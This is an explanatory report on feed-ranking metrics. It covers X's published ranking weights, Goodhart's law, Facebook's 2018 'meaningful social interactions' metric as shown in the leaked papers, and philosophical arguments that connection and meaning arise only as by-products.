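# Do metrics of meaning and connection fail in principle, or because the proxies are poor?

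## What the dispute is about and how a feed metric works

Social media companies calculate what to show each user, mostly from records of what people click, like and reply to. Some have tried to measure connection between people or time the user finds worthwhile. The best-known attempt, Facebook's 2018 "meaningful social interactions" metric, went wrong. The dispute is over whether any such metric had to fail, because connection and meaning cannot be counted or aimed at, or whether the companies chose poor proxies and put revenue first.

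Suppose the designers of a messaging app want friends to stay close, so they count the messages each pair of friends exchanges in a week. Closeness is the construct, the thing they want to measure, and the message count is the proxy, the quantity they measure in its place. The proxy is slightly misleading from the start, because two sisters who talk on the phone every Sunday score near zero, while two flatmates quarrelling over the rent score high. Still, across many thousands of pairs, closer friends probably do write more. Then the company tells the team to raise the count by ten per cent, and the proxy becomes a target. The team adds a badge for pairs who write every day. Soon people are sending a single emoji just before midnight to keep the badge, and the count rises while the friendships stay as they were. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation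 that a measure tends to lose its link to the construct once it becomes a target.

In this report, connection means a relationship or exchange in which people feel close to and cared for by one another. Meaning is the sense, or the fact, that an activity or a life is worthwhile and matters. The two can differ, since a person can feel that a year's work mattered and be mistaken.

### From predictions to an order

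A recommender is the software that picks and orders items for a feed. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual sequence. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast filter then narrows the pool from as many as billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model scores each candidate for a particular viewer, and a final step reorders the top of the list so that one topic or source does not fill it.

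The scores rest mainly on engagement, meaning recorded user actions on an item, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. For every candidate the model estimates how probable it is that this viewer will take each action. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

This is the ranking objective, the formula that turns predictions into an order. The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, but the company sets the weights.

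X, formerly Twitter, released the code behind its For You feed in August 2026, including the parameters that weigh the signals, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of that code made with the help of an AI model, gives weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link. The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) lists the same three. With those weights and some invented probabilities, here is how three posts would fare for one viewer who follows all three accounts:

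| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(copy link) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photo of her new flat | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.42 |
| A columnist's jab at a politician | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.025 + 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.825 |
| A discount code for running shoes | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.70 |

The columnist's post ranks first and the friend's photo last, although the viewer is at least four times as likely to like the photo as either of the other posts. But X adds 15 to the reply weight when the viewer and the author follow each other and the post is original. If the friend follows the viewer back, her reply term becomes 20 × 0.04 = 0.80 and her score rises to 1.02. The predictions stay the same, so the bonus alone moves her photo from last place to first.

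The real formula is longer. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions, some with negative weights (for muting, blocking or reporting), and five further adjustments after the sum. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that this viewer will act, not a count of what other people have already done. So one report does not cancel 468 likes, a common misreading that the paper corrects. The weight on a report is 468 times the size of the weight on a like (−234 against 0.5), but reports are so rare that the predicted probability of one is tiny.

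Companies choose a weight, such as 5 for a reply, partly by judgment. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports what 18 participants agreed on at a day-long workshop, where most of those from platforms came from seven large companies. According to the paper, platforms often want the weights that would keep users coming back longest, but there is no settled way to find them. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, so companies can try only a few combinations. Records of ordinary use give more precise estimates, but unobserved differences between users bias them. The weights therefore change over time. A file in Twitter's 2023 release, discussed in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, set a like at half a retweet and a reply at 27 retweets,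 so a reply counted 54 times as much as a like. In the 2026 code, a reply counts 10 times as much.

### Four levels at which a metric can be an objective

The claim that a platform "optimises for connection" can be read in at least four ways, and Cunningham and colleagues give a scheme for telling them apart. The broadest reading is the company goal, a headline figure such as daily active users or revenue for which the whole firm or a large team is responsible. The next is a team's long-run goal, typically set for six to twelve months, which the team measures by comparing users who received its new features with a holdout group who did not. The third is the launch test, which usually lasts one or two weeks and informs the decision whether to release a single change. The narrowest is the ranking formula, where the metric appears as a weighted predicted probability.

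A metric can be used at one of these levels and not the others, and different levels can lead to conflicting decisions about the same change. YouTube once lowered the ranking score of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks watch time had fallen by 0.5 per cent, but by three months it had recovered and risen past that of the comparison group. YouTube would have rejected the change in a two-week launch test judged on watch time, but the same change would have helped a team meet a six-month watch-time goal. Similarly, a company may give replies between friends a generous weight in ranking but still judge every launch by time spent, and those launch decisions will gradually determine what the feed is like.

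### Four claims inside "the metric fails"

Critics of these metrics often run together four claims that need different evidence. The boldest is that the construct cannot be measured at all.

Psychologists measure connection and meaning with questionnaires. The Meaning in Life Questionnaire, which Michael Steger and colleagues published in 2006, has ten statements, such as "I understand my life's meaning", that people rate from 1 (absolutely untrue) to 7 (absolutely true). For connection, researchers often measure loneliness instead. The UCLA Loneliness Scale has twenty questions, and one in its third version is "How often do you feel close to people?", with answers from "never" to "always". Researchers add up the answers and then test the total. Stray and colleagues list the usual checks: whether the same people give similar answers when asked again, whether answers to different items are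 consistent, whether scores correlate with other accepted measures of the same thing, and whether the scale captures something that measures of other things miss.

A scale that passes such checks is an imperfect measurement, but still a measurement, so it is hard to defend the claim that nothing tracks how close people feel or whether life seems meaningful to them. The claim is more plausible when it concerns whether their relationships are in fact close or their lives in fact meaningful. A man whose friends are all secretly bored by him may sincerely tick "always", and his answers to a questionnaire won't reveal their boredom.

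The scales also have a practical weakness, because feeds hardly move them. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations (a standard measure of how widely people's scores spread). By standard sample-size calculations, an experiment needs around 6,300 people in each group to detect a shift of 0.05, and nearly 40,000 to detect a shift of 0.02. Cunningham and colleagues warn against reading a null result as proof that platforms have no effect, and the warning applies to Facebook's 2018 metric, which made no detectable difference to general well-being.

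Someone who accepts that the questionnaires measure the construct may still doubt that it can be measured from behaviour, such as a log of taps. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study of Twitter's ranking, separates what users' actions suggest they want (revealed preferences) from what they say they want (stated preferences). It reports finding almost no earlier studies of how well ranking algorithms serve stated preferences. There are several reasons to expect the two to differ. A like on a picture of a singer at an awards show could be for the singer, the show or the dress. Older users may read more slowly, so viewing time overstates how much they enjoyed a post. People also stare at things they would never recommend, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* warns that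 ranking by such involuntary attention amplifies trash.

The obvious remedy is to ask users directly, and several platforms do. They ask a small random sample of users about one post, for instance whether it was worth their time. They then train a model to predict how everybody else would have answered, and put the prediction into the ranking formula. The model relies partly on engagement data, so behaviour still affects the ranking. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for roughly 4 per cent of the variation. The wording of the question also matters. "Worth your time" is such a low bar that it barely separates somewhat worthwhile posts from very worthwhile ones. Questions about a whole life, such as whether a user agrees with "I understand my life's meaning", fit the formula even less well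 because it scores single posts.

The next claim is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people target it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. The messaging app can illustrate all four. First, if the company picks out the pairs with the highest message counts, it also picks out people who break every sentence into five messages, so it is partly selecting for the error in its proxy. Second, the relation between message counts and closeness can change at the extreme, since ten messages a day may go with closeness and four hundred with a crisis. Third, close friends write often, but prompting people to write does not necessarily make them closer. Fourth, some people will cheat, for example by sending automatic messages.

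X may be a current example of the last kind. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user named Mick examines a later release of the code and reports that it includes labels for posts that push people to reply. As described there, such posts get no credit for predicted replies. He could not confirm that X had switched this on. If his reading is right, X has had to defend its reply signal against people fishing for replies.

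Decay is only a tendency, though, and its exceptions can be stated exactly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes G for the goal, M for the proxy and ξ for the discrepancy, so that G = M + ξ. To model increasing optimisation, it keeps only the cases where M exceeds a threshold m, then raises m and tracks E[G | M > m], the average value of the goal in the remaining cases. In the strong form of Goodhart's law, this average sinks towards the worst possible value as m rises, so optimising the proxy destroys the goal. In other cases, the proxy and goal stay correlated and the average rises to its maximum. Which outcome a company gets depends on how the discrepancy for its particular proxy behaves when M is very high. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) adds that proxies often come in chains. For example, citations stand in for scientific impact,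 which itself stands in for what a university wants from its scientists. A message count likewise stands in for contact, which stands in for closeness, and a discrepancy can arise at each step.

The remaining claim, which concerns action more than measurement, is that the state cannot be produced by aiming at it. Jon Elster calls such states "essential by-products", meaning that they can come about only through actions taken for some other end. This could be true even if the measure were flawless. A sleep laboratory can record to the minute when a patient falls asleep, but a patient who tries hard to fall asleep will still lie awake. The claim also leaves open who must not aim at the state. A host who seats two shy guests together is aiming at their friendship, while the guests are only having dinner, and a platform might be more like the host.

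Only two of the four objections describe failures in principle as stated: that the construct cannot be measured, and that the state cannot be aimed at. The objection about behaviour concerns one source of data, and better questions could at least partly answer it. Whether decay is a failure in principle depends on how strong the claim is. It would be one if every measure of connection broke down under any pressure strong enough to be useful, but Goodhart's law does not establish this, since some proxies remain accurate under pressure.

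### When a good measure loses

A metric of connection can fail even when the idea is sound and the proxy is good, because the company gives another metric more weight. Both sides of the dispute tend to assume instead that if the idea was sound, the proxy must have been bad. Suppose the messaging company measures closeness with a short monthly questionnaire whose results predict which friendships will last. It runs a test and learns that removing the daily badge raises closeness but lowers daily active users by one per cent. The company keeps the badge because daily active users count for more in its company-level goal, even though it can measure closeness well and its designers know how to increase it.

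Such conflicts are ordinary. Stray and colleagues, several of whom work on large recommenders, write that when a change improves the value it was built for but engagement drops, people inside the company negotiate over whether the gain justifies the loss. Companies often set a limit in advance on how much a change may lower other metrics. From outside, it is hard to tell whether a connection metric was a poor proxy or the company chose to protect other metrics instead, because in both cases the company announced the metric and its users ended up no closer. Outsiders would need the test results and the record of who decided what to tell the two apart.

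## Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric

Outsiders have some of those records for Facebook's 2018 metric. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal ran a series based on internal Facebook documents. By October, 17 news organisations had obtained redacted copies of documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and to Congress. The company's announcements and its spokespeople's replies are public, but the point values, the internal findings and the private reasons for the change come from the leaked documents. These record what particular employees measured or believed, and had not been reviewed externally.

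### The fall in commenting and the promise of January 2018

People commented, liked and reshared less on Facebook throughout 2017. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report from leaked memos that personal posts, such as a few lines and a photo about a dog's death, had also been declining for years and that nothing had stopped the decline. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. One data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams studying the decline "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they suspected that the amount of video and other professionally made content was part of the problem.

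Facebook publicly gave well-being as its reason for the change. Ginsberg and Burke (2017), who both worked at Facebook, set out the research in *Hard Questions* in December, a month before the change. They argued that the effect of social media depends on how people use it. In one experiment, University of Michigan students who had to read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who had to post or talk to friends there. In a study that Facebook ran with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University, people who sent or received more messages, comments and posts reported improvements in loneliness, depression and social support, especially when they were talking with close friends. The improvements went with one-to-one contact, not with status updates addressed to everybody. This second result is a correlation, so people may also write more because they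 already feel better.

Facebook also took over a slogan, "time well spent". Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and Joe Edelman, a sociologist and designer, developed the idea in 2013 to oppose addictive design, according to *Peter Houston talks*. On 4 January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, promised to make sure "that time spent on Facebook is time well spent", as DW's *Zuckerberg makes 'fixing' Facebook a personal goal* (2018) reported. He did not mention where the phrase came from. That August, after Apple, Alphabet and Facebook had all released tools for tracking screen time, Quartz's *Technology’s “Time Well Spent” movement has lost its meaning* said that a social movement had become a marketing strategy.

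Zuckerberg announced the ranking change on 11 January. In a post quoted in Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018), he said he was changing the goal he gave his product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them "have more meaningful social interactions". He expected time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall at first, but thought the business would benefit in the long run.

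On the same day, Mosseri (2018), then head of Facebook's main feed, News Feed, explained the changes in *Bringing People Closer Together*. Posts from friends and family would rise, as would posts likely to start a back-and-forth among friends, such as a request for travel tips. Publishers and businesses would lose reach, but they would lose less if friends talked to one another about their posts. Facebook would continue to demote posts that goad people into commenting. Publishers could therefore still appear in the feed if people argued or chatted in the comments on their posts.

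Time spent on Facebook fell by roughly 5 per cent in the last quarter of 2017, before the announcement. WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) reports that Zuckerberg attributed the drop to earlier changes, including some to video recommendations. The number of daily users rose slightly over the same months, from 1.37 to 1.4 billion.

### Points for each action

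Facebook put the formula together quickly. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* quotes a leaked note of 21 December 2017 whose writers asked how they could use "rigorous research and science" to set the weights in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who interacted with them than about how. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

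Staff also used experiments that had given some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments. They predicted from the results how many more posts people would write after each kind of feedback. The scale therefore reflected both what users called meaningful and what got them to post more.

Metz and Hagey and Horwitz agree on most of the values that resulted:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
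| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 according to Metz, 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the two people were, using 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers.

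Suppose a woman posts a photo of her old dog, and her friends respond with 150 likes, six "love" reactions and two long comments. A political page posts a jibe at a rival party and gets 10 likes, 20 "angry" reactions and 40 long comments, all from strangers. If interactions between friends count in full, the scores are:

| | Dog photo, among friends | Political jibe, among strangers |
|---|---|---|
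| Likes | 150 × 1 = 150 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Reactions | 6 × 5 = 30 | 20 × 5 = 100 |
| Long comments | 2 × 30 = 60 | 40 × 30 = 1,200 |
| Sum | 240 | 1,310 |
| Multiplier | 1 | 0.3 |
| Score | 240 | 393 |

The jibe wins even though the formula cuts the points for strangers' interactions by 70 per cent, because a long comment from a stranger is still worth nine likes from friends. With the same likes and reactions, the jibe needed only 23 long comments to tie with the dog post. It would have scored 655 if the people quarrelling had belonged to the same group. A comment with five different words earned 30 points whether it was a condolence or an insult.

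Facebook used this score, which counts interactions that have already happened, to measure its success. The ranking formula used predictions of the same interactions.

### Early results

The metric worked at first by Facebook's own measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that tests in August 2018 showed it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Metz describes a leaked research note from November 2019 that called it "beneficial for most metrics", including revenue, throughout 2018. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz reports that time spent looking at the News Feed rose. Both could be right, since one figure covers the whole platform and the other only the feed, but the published extracts don't settle it.

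The gains were uneven. In April 2018 Facebook found that the metric was reducing daily use among people with Android phones in India, and by the end of September Facebook was mixing more video into feeds in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for the metric no longer increased sessions (visits to the app), and that ranking public content was a better way to increase them.

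Users' opinions were also mixed. According to one memo, people found material from close connections more meaningful than material from distant acquaintances, and it was also more trustworthy. But in repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had dropped.

### Outrage and reshares

That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's pieces on animals and self-care had trouble reaching readers. He said his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Peretti had a stake in the ranking, because BuzzFeed's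 traffic had fallen 13 per cent in the first half of the year.

Facebook's researchers investigated Peretti's complaint. In a November 2018 memo, one of them reported that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks, and that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed when they looked at 13 other popular publishers and domains. This evidence is independent of Peretti's account, but it doesn't show how much of the pattern the new metric caused, since angry comment threads may also have attracted clicks before 2018.

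Political parties gave similar accounts. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team blamed the algorithm for a shift in its posts from an estimated 50 per cent negative to 80 per cent. Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that has become more negative has a reason to blame Facebook. Still, campaigners seldom volunteer such a change, and the complaints came from several countries.

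Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found that insults and threats on public Spanish pages about politics rose 43 per cent in 15 months. This is weaker evidence of the metric's effect than it appears, because the period began before the metric existed, with the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, which could explain much of the rise.

Drawing on the company's own data, Facebook researchers wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares." Part of the formula, which staff called "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions), raised a post if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. A post could therefore appear in someone's feed because strangers several reshares away were likely to engage with it. Early tests found that reducing this component for civic and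 health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Zuckerberg resisted extending it to all posts if doing so would lower MSI substantially.

Some of the trouble came from ordinary engineering flaws. Facebook usually demoted a bad post by halving its score. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit, according to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), the Washington Post's report on the leaked papers. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts reached a billion, so halving their scores still left them at the top of the feed.

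### The angry reaction

Facebook had added five reaction emoji to the like button in 2016: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". It began to weight them heavily in 2017, before the new metric existed, on the theory that an emoji took more effort than a like and showed a stronger feeling. Merrill and Oremus give the later changes, all from leaked documents:

| Date | Worth of an "angry" reaction, in likes | Other reactions |
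|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | "love" and "sad" go up to 2 |

Metz dates the last step to around 1 October. A staff member had warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and clickbait. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on civic and health misinformation and on toxic posts. In April that year Facebook introduced a way to demote posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions, though the papers don't show how widely the company used it. Starting in July, staff proposed lower weights, but the company dropped a worldwide version at the last minute. One staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won by not distinguishing between emotions.

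The September 2020 revision also removed points for single-character comments. Until then, a comment with only a full stop counted as much as 15 likes, and people used such comments to push posts up the feed.

The Post's headline contrasted five points for anger with one for a like. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that all five new reactions had the same weight. Reason (2021) added that people clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times, so "love" had about 25 times as much influence on the feed overall. Both points are correct, and they rule out the idea that Facebook singled out anger for reward. The data scientists had a narrower concern, that the posts that gained from angry reactions were disproportionately bad ones. When Facebook set the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation and less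 graphic violence and were just as active.

### Facebook's defence

A spokeswoman told Metz that the metric was no "sea change", because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares. She said that it was based on a significant amount of internal and external research, and that Facebook had run three tests before launch, applying the scale at various strengths to a subset of users. Metz reports no results from them. Ethan Zuckerman, of the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, told her that such a change needed thousands of different tests.

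However, more tests of the same kind might not have helped. Such tests can show how users respond when the system reorders existing posts. They reveal little about how publishers and political parties will respond, because these groups have little reason to write differently until most of their readers' feeds have changed. The harm that Peretti and the Polish party described would mostly have appeared after launch.

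Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering at Facebook, said that people exploit any optimisation in some way and that the company had an integrity team to limit the damage. In 2021 Facebook began giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom told Hagey and Horwitz that the downsides of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits for such sensitive subjects.

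Other replies were broader. In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a spokesperson denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions. That is surely right, but the researchers had made a smaller claim, that the change pushed some publishers and parties towards anger. The spokesperson added that research showed meaningful engagement with friends and family on Facebook to be better for well-being than the alternative. In the same month Clegg (2021), Facebook's vice president of global affairs, wrote in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* that research on social media and well-being was far from settled. Facebook had justified the metric by its effect on well-being, so the two statements are hard to combine in the metric's defence.

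Clegg also accused the Journal of "cherry-picking", and said that some proposed fixes had drawbacks that outweighed their benefits. Outsiders can only partly check this. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published 37 of the leaked files on ranking in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, but withheld two notes from the main series on the metric because they contained sensitive information.

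### Closeness, well-being and today's Feed

The reporting on the leaked papers covers comments, clicks and anger in detail, but includes no measurement of whether users felt closer to their friends after the change. The platform workshop paper discussed in the previous section reports no detectable difference in general well-being. Merrill and Oremus describe related experiments in which Facebook showed some people's posts more often to randomly chosen friends, then stopped and checked whether each pair kept communicating. A researcher hypothesised that Facebook could make relationships closer this way. Continued communication would be only indirect evidence of closeness, and the Post doesn't give the results.

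In *What Are Meaningful Social Interactions in Today's Media Landscape?*, Litt, Zhao and colleagues, including Burke, later asked more than 4,600 people in the United States, India and Japan to describe a recent social interaction. The meaningful ones had an emotional, informational or tangible impact. The study helps define meaningful interaction, but it doesn't test the 2018 ranking.

Facebook kept revising what it ranked for. In May 2019 it announced in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* that it was asking people to list their closest friends and to say which links they found worthwhile, so that it could predict both.

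Meta, Facebook's parent company, still used the word "meaningful" in its online description of Facebook's Feed in March 2026. According to that description, the system combines more than 100 prediction models. One of the predictions it uses most is the likelihood that someone will "meaningfully interact" with a post, through some combination of commenting, liking, reacting, sharing "and/or spending time viewing it". In 2018 Zuckerberg had contrasted meaningful interaction with passive viewing, so the term now includes some of what he meant to reduce. The most-used predictions also include how long someone will watch a video and how many further replies a post will get if they comment on it. The system makes less use of the predicted likelihood that they will find the post worth their time. After ranking posts from friends, groups and pages, it adds recommended posts from accounts the user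 has no connection with, and then advertisements.

People who think connection comes only as a by-product believe Facebook went wrong by aiming for it at all, and expect that different weights would have produced another imitation of friendship. Those who blame the proxies argue that Facebook rewarded long comments from almost anyone and got quarrels, which better measures of closeness would have distinguished from friendship. A third reading is that by 2019 Facebook knew which parts of the formula did harm, and kept them because they sustained usage and therefore revenue.

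## The case that connection and meaning come only as by-products

The idea that people can't get some good things by aiming at them is much older than social media. John Stuart Mill came to it after a breakdown that left him dejected for months. In his *Autobiography* (1873), he recalls asking himself, at twenty, whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for came about immediately, and realising that he would not. He still believed that happiness was the goal of life, but he now thought people found it only by focusing on something else, such as the good of others or an art they loved for its own sake. He also thought that asking yourself whether you are happy stops you being happy.

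Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that the impulse towards pleasure defeats its own aim when it becomes too strong, which he called the paradox of hedonism. A man who keeps checking how much he is enjoying a game misses its full excitement, which comes from wanting to win. The pleasures of kindness likewise depend on wanting to help somebody for their own sake. But Sidgwick thought a sensible hedonist who saw the danger could put pleasure out of mind for a while without much difficulty, so he did not conclude that pursuing pleasure was futile.

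Viktor Frankl, a Viennese psychiatrist who survived the Nazi concentration camps, wrote in a later preface to *Man's Search for Meaning* that happiness and success must "ensue" from devotion to a cause or to another person. But Frankl thought people could and should look for meaning, and that they found it in work, in love and in how they faced suffering they could not avoid. On his view, a woman who spends her evenings wondering whether her life has meaning would do better to look for something that needs doing.

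### Elster's definition

Jon Elster, a Norwegian philosopher and social scientist, turned these observations into a general account in *States that are essentially by-products* (1981), which he expanded into a chapter of the same title in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). He argued that nobody can bring about an essential by-product "intelligently and intentionally", because the attempt prevents it. It comes only from actions taken for other ends.

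The word "only" excludes benefits that people can also pursue directly. A commuter who cycles to save money gets fit as a by-product, but she could also have cycled to get fit, so fitness is not an essential by-product. Spontaneity is an essential by-product, since a person who is working at being spontaneous isn't spontaneous. Such a state can't be brought about intelligently, though an attempt may succeed by luck. In *Explaining Social Behavior*, Elster mentions a child who orders someone to laugh, and the person laughs because the order is so preposterous.

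The same book says that in such cases an action brings a person one thing only when she takes it for the sake of another. A scholar who works hard to explain the biology of emotion, and succeeds, may earn a high reputation, but Elster thinks she is less likely to earn it if reputation was her aim all along. Someone who joins a political movement solely to build his own character will fail, or succeed only by accident. Other examples are falling asleep, forgetting something, coming to believe something and getting over a stutter. The 1981 paper adds a diarist who wants posterity to admire his unrivalled sincerity, and a person who wants to be well known as an anonymous donor.

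The attempts in these examples fail for different reasons. Trying to sleep keeps a person alert, but sleeping at will is not a contradiction, and a pill gets round the difficulty. A famous anonymous donor is a contradiction in terms, so no technique could make someone one. Sincerity can't be achieved for effect because part of being sincere is not speaking for effect. A clever designer might find a way round the obstacle if connection is like sleep, but would have to worry about people's motives as well as their behaviour if it is like sincerity.

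Elster names two mistakes about states that arise only as by-products. The "moral fallacy" is trying to bring one about because it would be useful or desirable, although the attempt is certain to fail. The "intellectual fallacy" is explaining such a state as the result of somebody's design, when its presence is a sign that nobody was trying to produce it. Suppose a product team finds that an online group for parents of premature babies is unusually close. The team credits a feature that welcomes new members, and adds it to every group on the site. But the parents became close while trying to get their babies through the winter, and the feature doesn't bring members of other groups, such as one about used cars, any closer.

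Elster allows for indirect means. He cites Pascal's advice to would-be believers, which was to practice religion as if they believed until they really did. This works best if they eventually forget that they set out to make themselves believe.

Other people can also produce states that a person cannot produce alone. People cannot tickle themselves, but a friend can tickle them, and a comedian can make an audience laugh on purpose. Commands work less well, because obeying an order to be spontaneous is not spontaneous. Trying to impress people tends to fail once they notice the effort. Aiming to produce a state in someone else is therefore often harmless, but it causes problems when the other person has to act on the aim or sees through it.

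### The hospital visitor and the concert ticket

Michael Stocker, in *The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories* (1976), uses an example to show why motives might matter so much in friendship. You are in hospital after a long illness, bored and restless, and Smith comes to see you, not for the first time. You thank him warmly for crossing town. He protests that he is only doing his duty. You take this for modesty until you realize he means it. He came because he thought he ought to, and he would have visited anyone else who needed cheering up as badly.

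Stocker was attacking moral theories that leave no room for acting out of friendship, and he wasn't writing about by-products. Still, his example shows that Smith can do everything a friend visibly does without being much of a friend. A log of his visits would suggest a close friendship, but the patient asked why he came and was disappointed by the answer.

Hartmut Rosa, a German sociologist, objects more to trying to control connection and meaning than to aiming at them. *Acceleration and Resonance*, Schiermer's interview with Rosa, credits him with a wide-ranging sociology of acceleration, the speeding up of modern life. Rosa's later work is about "resonance", his term for a relation in which a person, a piece of music or a job affects someone, who responds and is changed. Nobody can produce resonance on demand, so a person who buys a concert ticket may still not be moved by the music.

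Blue Labyrinths' *Resonance Theory* (2021) summarises Rosa's thesis as the claim that the more people control something, the more alienated from it they become. Rosa traces the urge to control to the fear of falling behind, since people expect to lose their jobs, and firms expect to close, if they do not keep getting faster and more efficient. A company that redesigns its feed because people are commenting less fits this description. But Rosa also calls for institutional reforms that would favour resonance, so he must think institutions can make it more likely even though they cannot manufacture it.

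### The argument against platform metrics

Put together, these ideas give an argument that no metric of connection can work:

1. Connection is an essential by-product, so people achieve it only while aiming at something else.
2. When a platform makes a measure of connection its target, it makes connection an aim.
3. Aiming at an essential by-product defeats it.
4. Therefore a platform that targets a measure of connection will fail to produce connection.

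The same argument can be made about meaning. This version is reconstructed from Elster and the older writers. Elster published his account two decades before Facebook and applied it to politics, art and everyday life.

Rosa has written about social media in a working paper, which the University of Erfurt announced in *Hartmut Rosa presents a working paper on 'Social Media Filters and Resonances'*. The paper applies resonance theory to how a democracy forms public opinion, and attributes recent changes to much more than social media, so its subject is not closely related to whether a feed can bring friends closer.

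In *Social Media and the McDonaldization of Friendship*, Bakardjieva argues that social media "smuggle formal rationality" into the most basic kinds of social contact, most clearly by redefining what a friend is. Formal rationality is the sociologist Max Weber's term for organising life by rules and calculation. Someone could accept her objection to calculation while denying that friendship is a by-product, or the reverse, since a person can aim too hard at closeness without counting anything.

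### Can people aim at closeness?

The first premise is too strong, because people often make friends on purpose. Aiming at connection doesn't defeat the attempt when a man who has just moved to Leeds joins a running club to meet people, or when a mother drives her teenage son to school because he talks to her in the car.

A weaker version is easier to defend. In *Explaining Social Behavior*, Elster describes essential by-products as states that people cannot achieve when wanting them is their *only* motive. So the man in Leeds also needs some interest in running, or in the runners. If one of them tells him about her divorce and he thinks only about whether they are bonding, he will miss what she says. He can join the club to make friends, but during the conversation he has to listen to her. Sidgwick recommended much the same approach to hedonists.

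Wanting closeness is also less self-directed than wanting pleasure, which weakens the comparison. A man who pursues his own pleasure has his attention on himself, while a man who wants to be closer to his sister has at least some of his attention on her, and wanting to be close to her is already part of caring about her. Suppose Smith had told the patient that he came because he missed him and didn't want them to drift apart. Smith would be openly aiming at connection, and few patients would be disappointed to hear it. Stocker's example shows that motives other than affection can spoil a visit, but it does not show that the wish for closeness is one of them.

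For meaning, the answer depends on whether the word refers to a fact or a feeling. A surgeon who operates mainly to feel that her life matters still saves her patients, so her work is no less worthwhile. The feeling is more vulnerable to being pursued directly. In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster describes how the historian E. P. Thompson was asked whether a rally in Trafalgar Square would have any impact. Thompson replied that this wasn't really the point, because the rally gave people self-respect. He added that Chartism, the nineteenth-century British campaign for wider voting rights, had been "terribly good for the Chartists" although they never got their Charter. Elster answers that the Chartists gained self-respect because they seriously believed they might win. He makes the same point about chess, where a player who claims to care only for elegance is fooling himself, because there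 are no elegant ways of losing.

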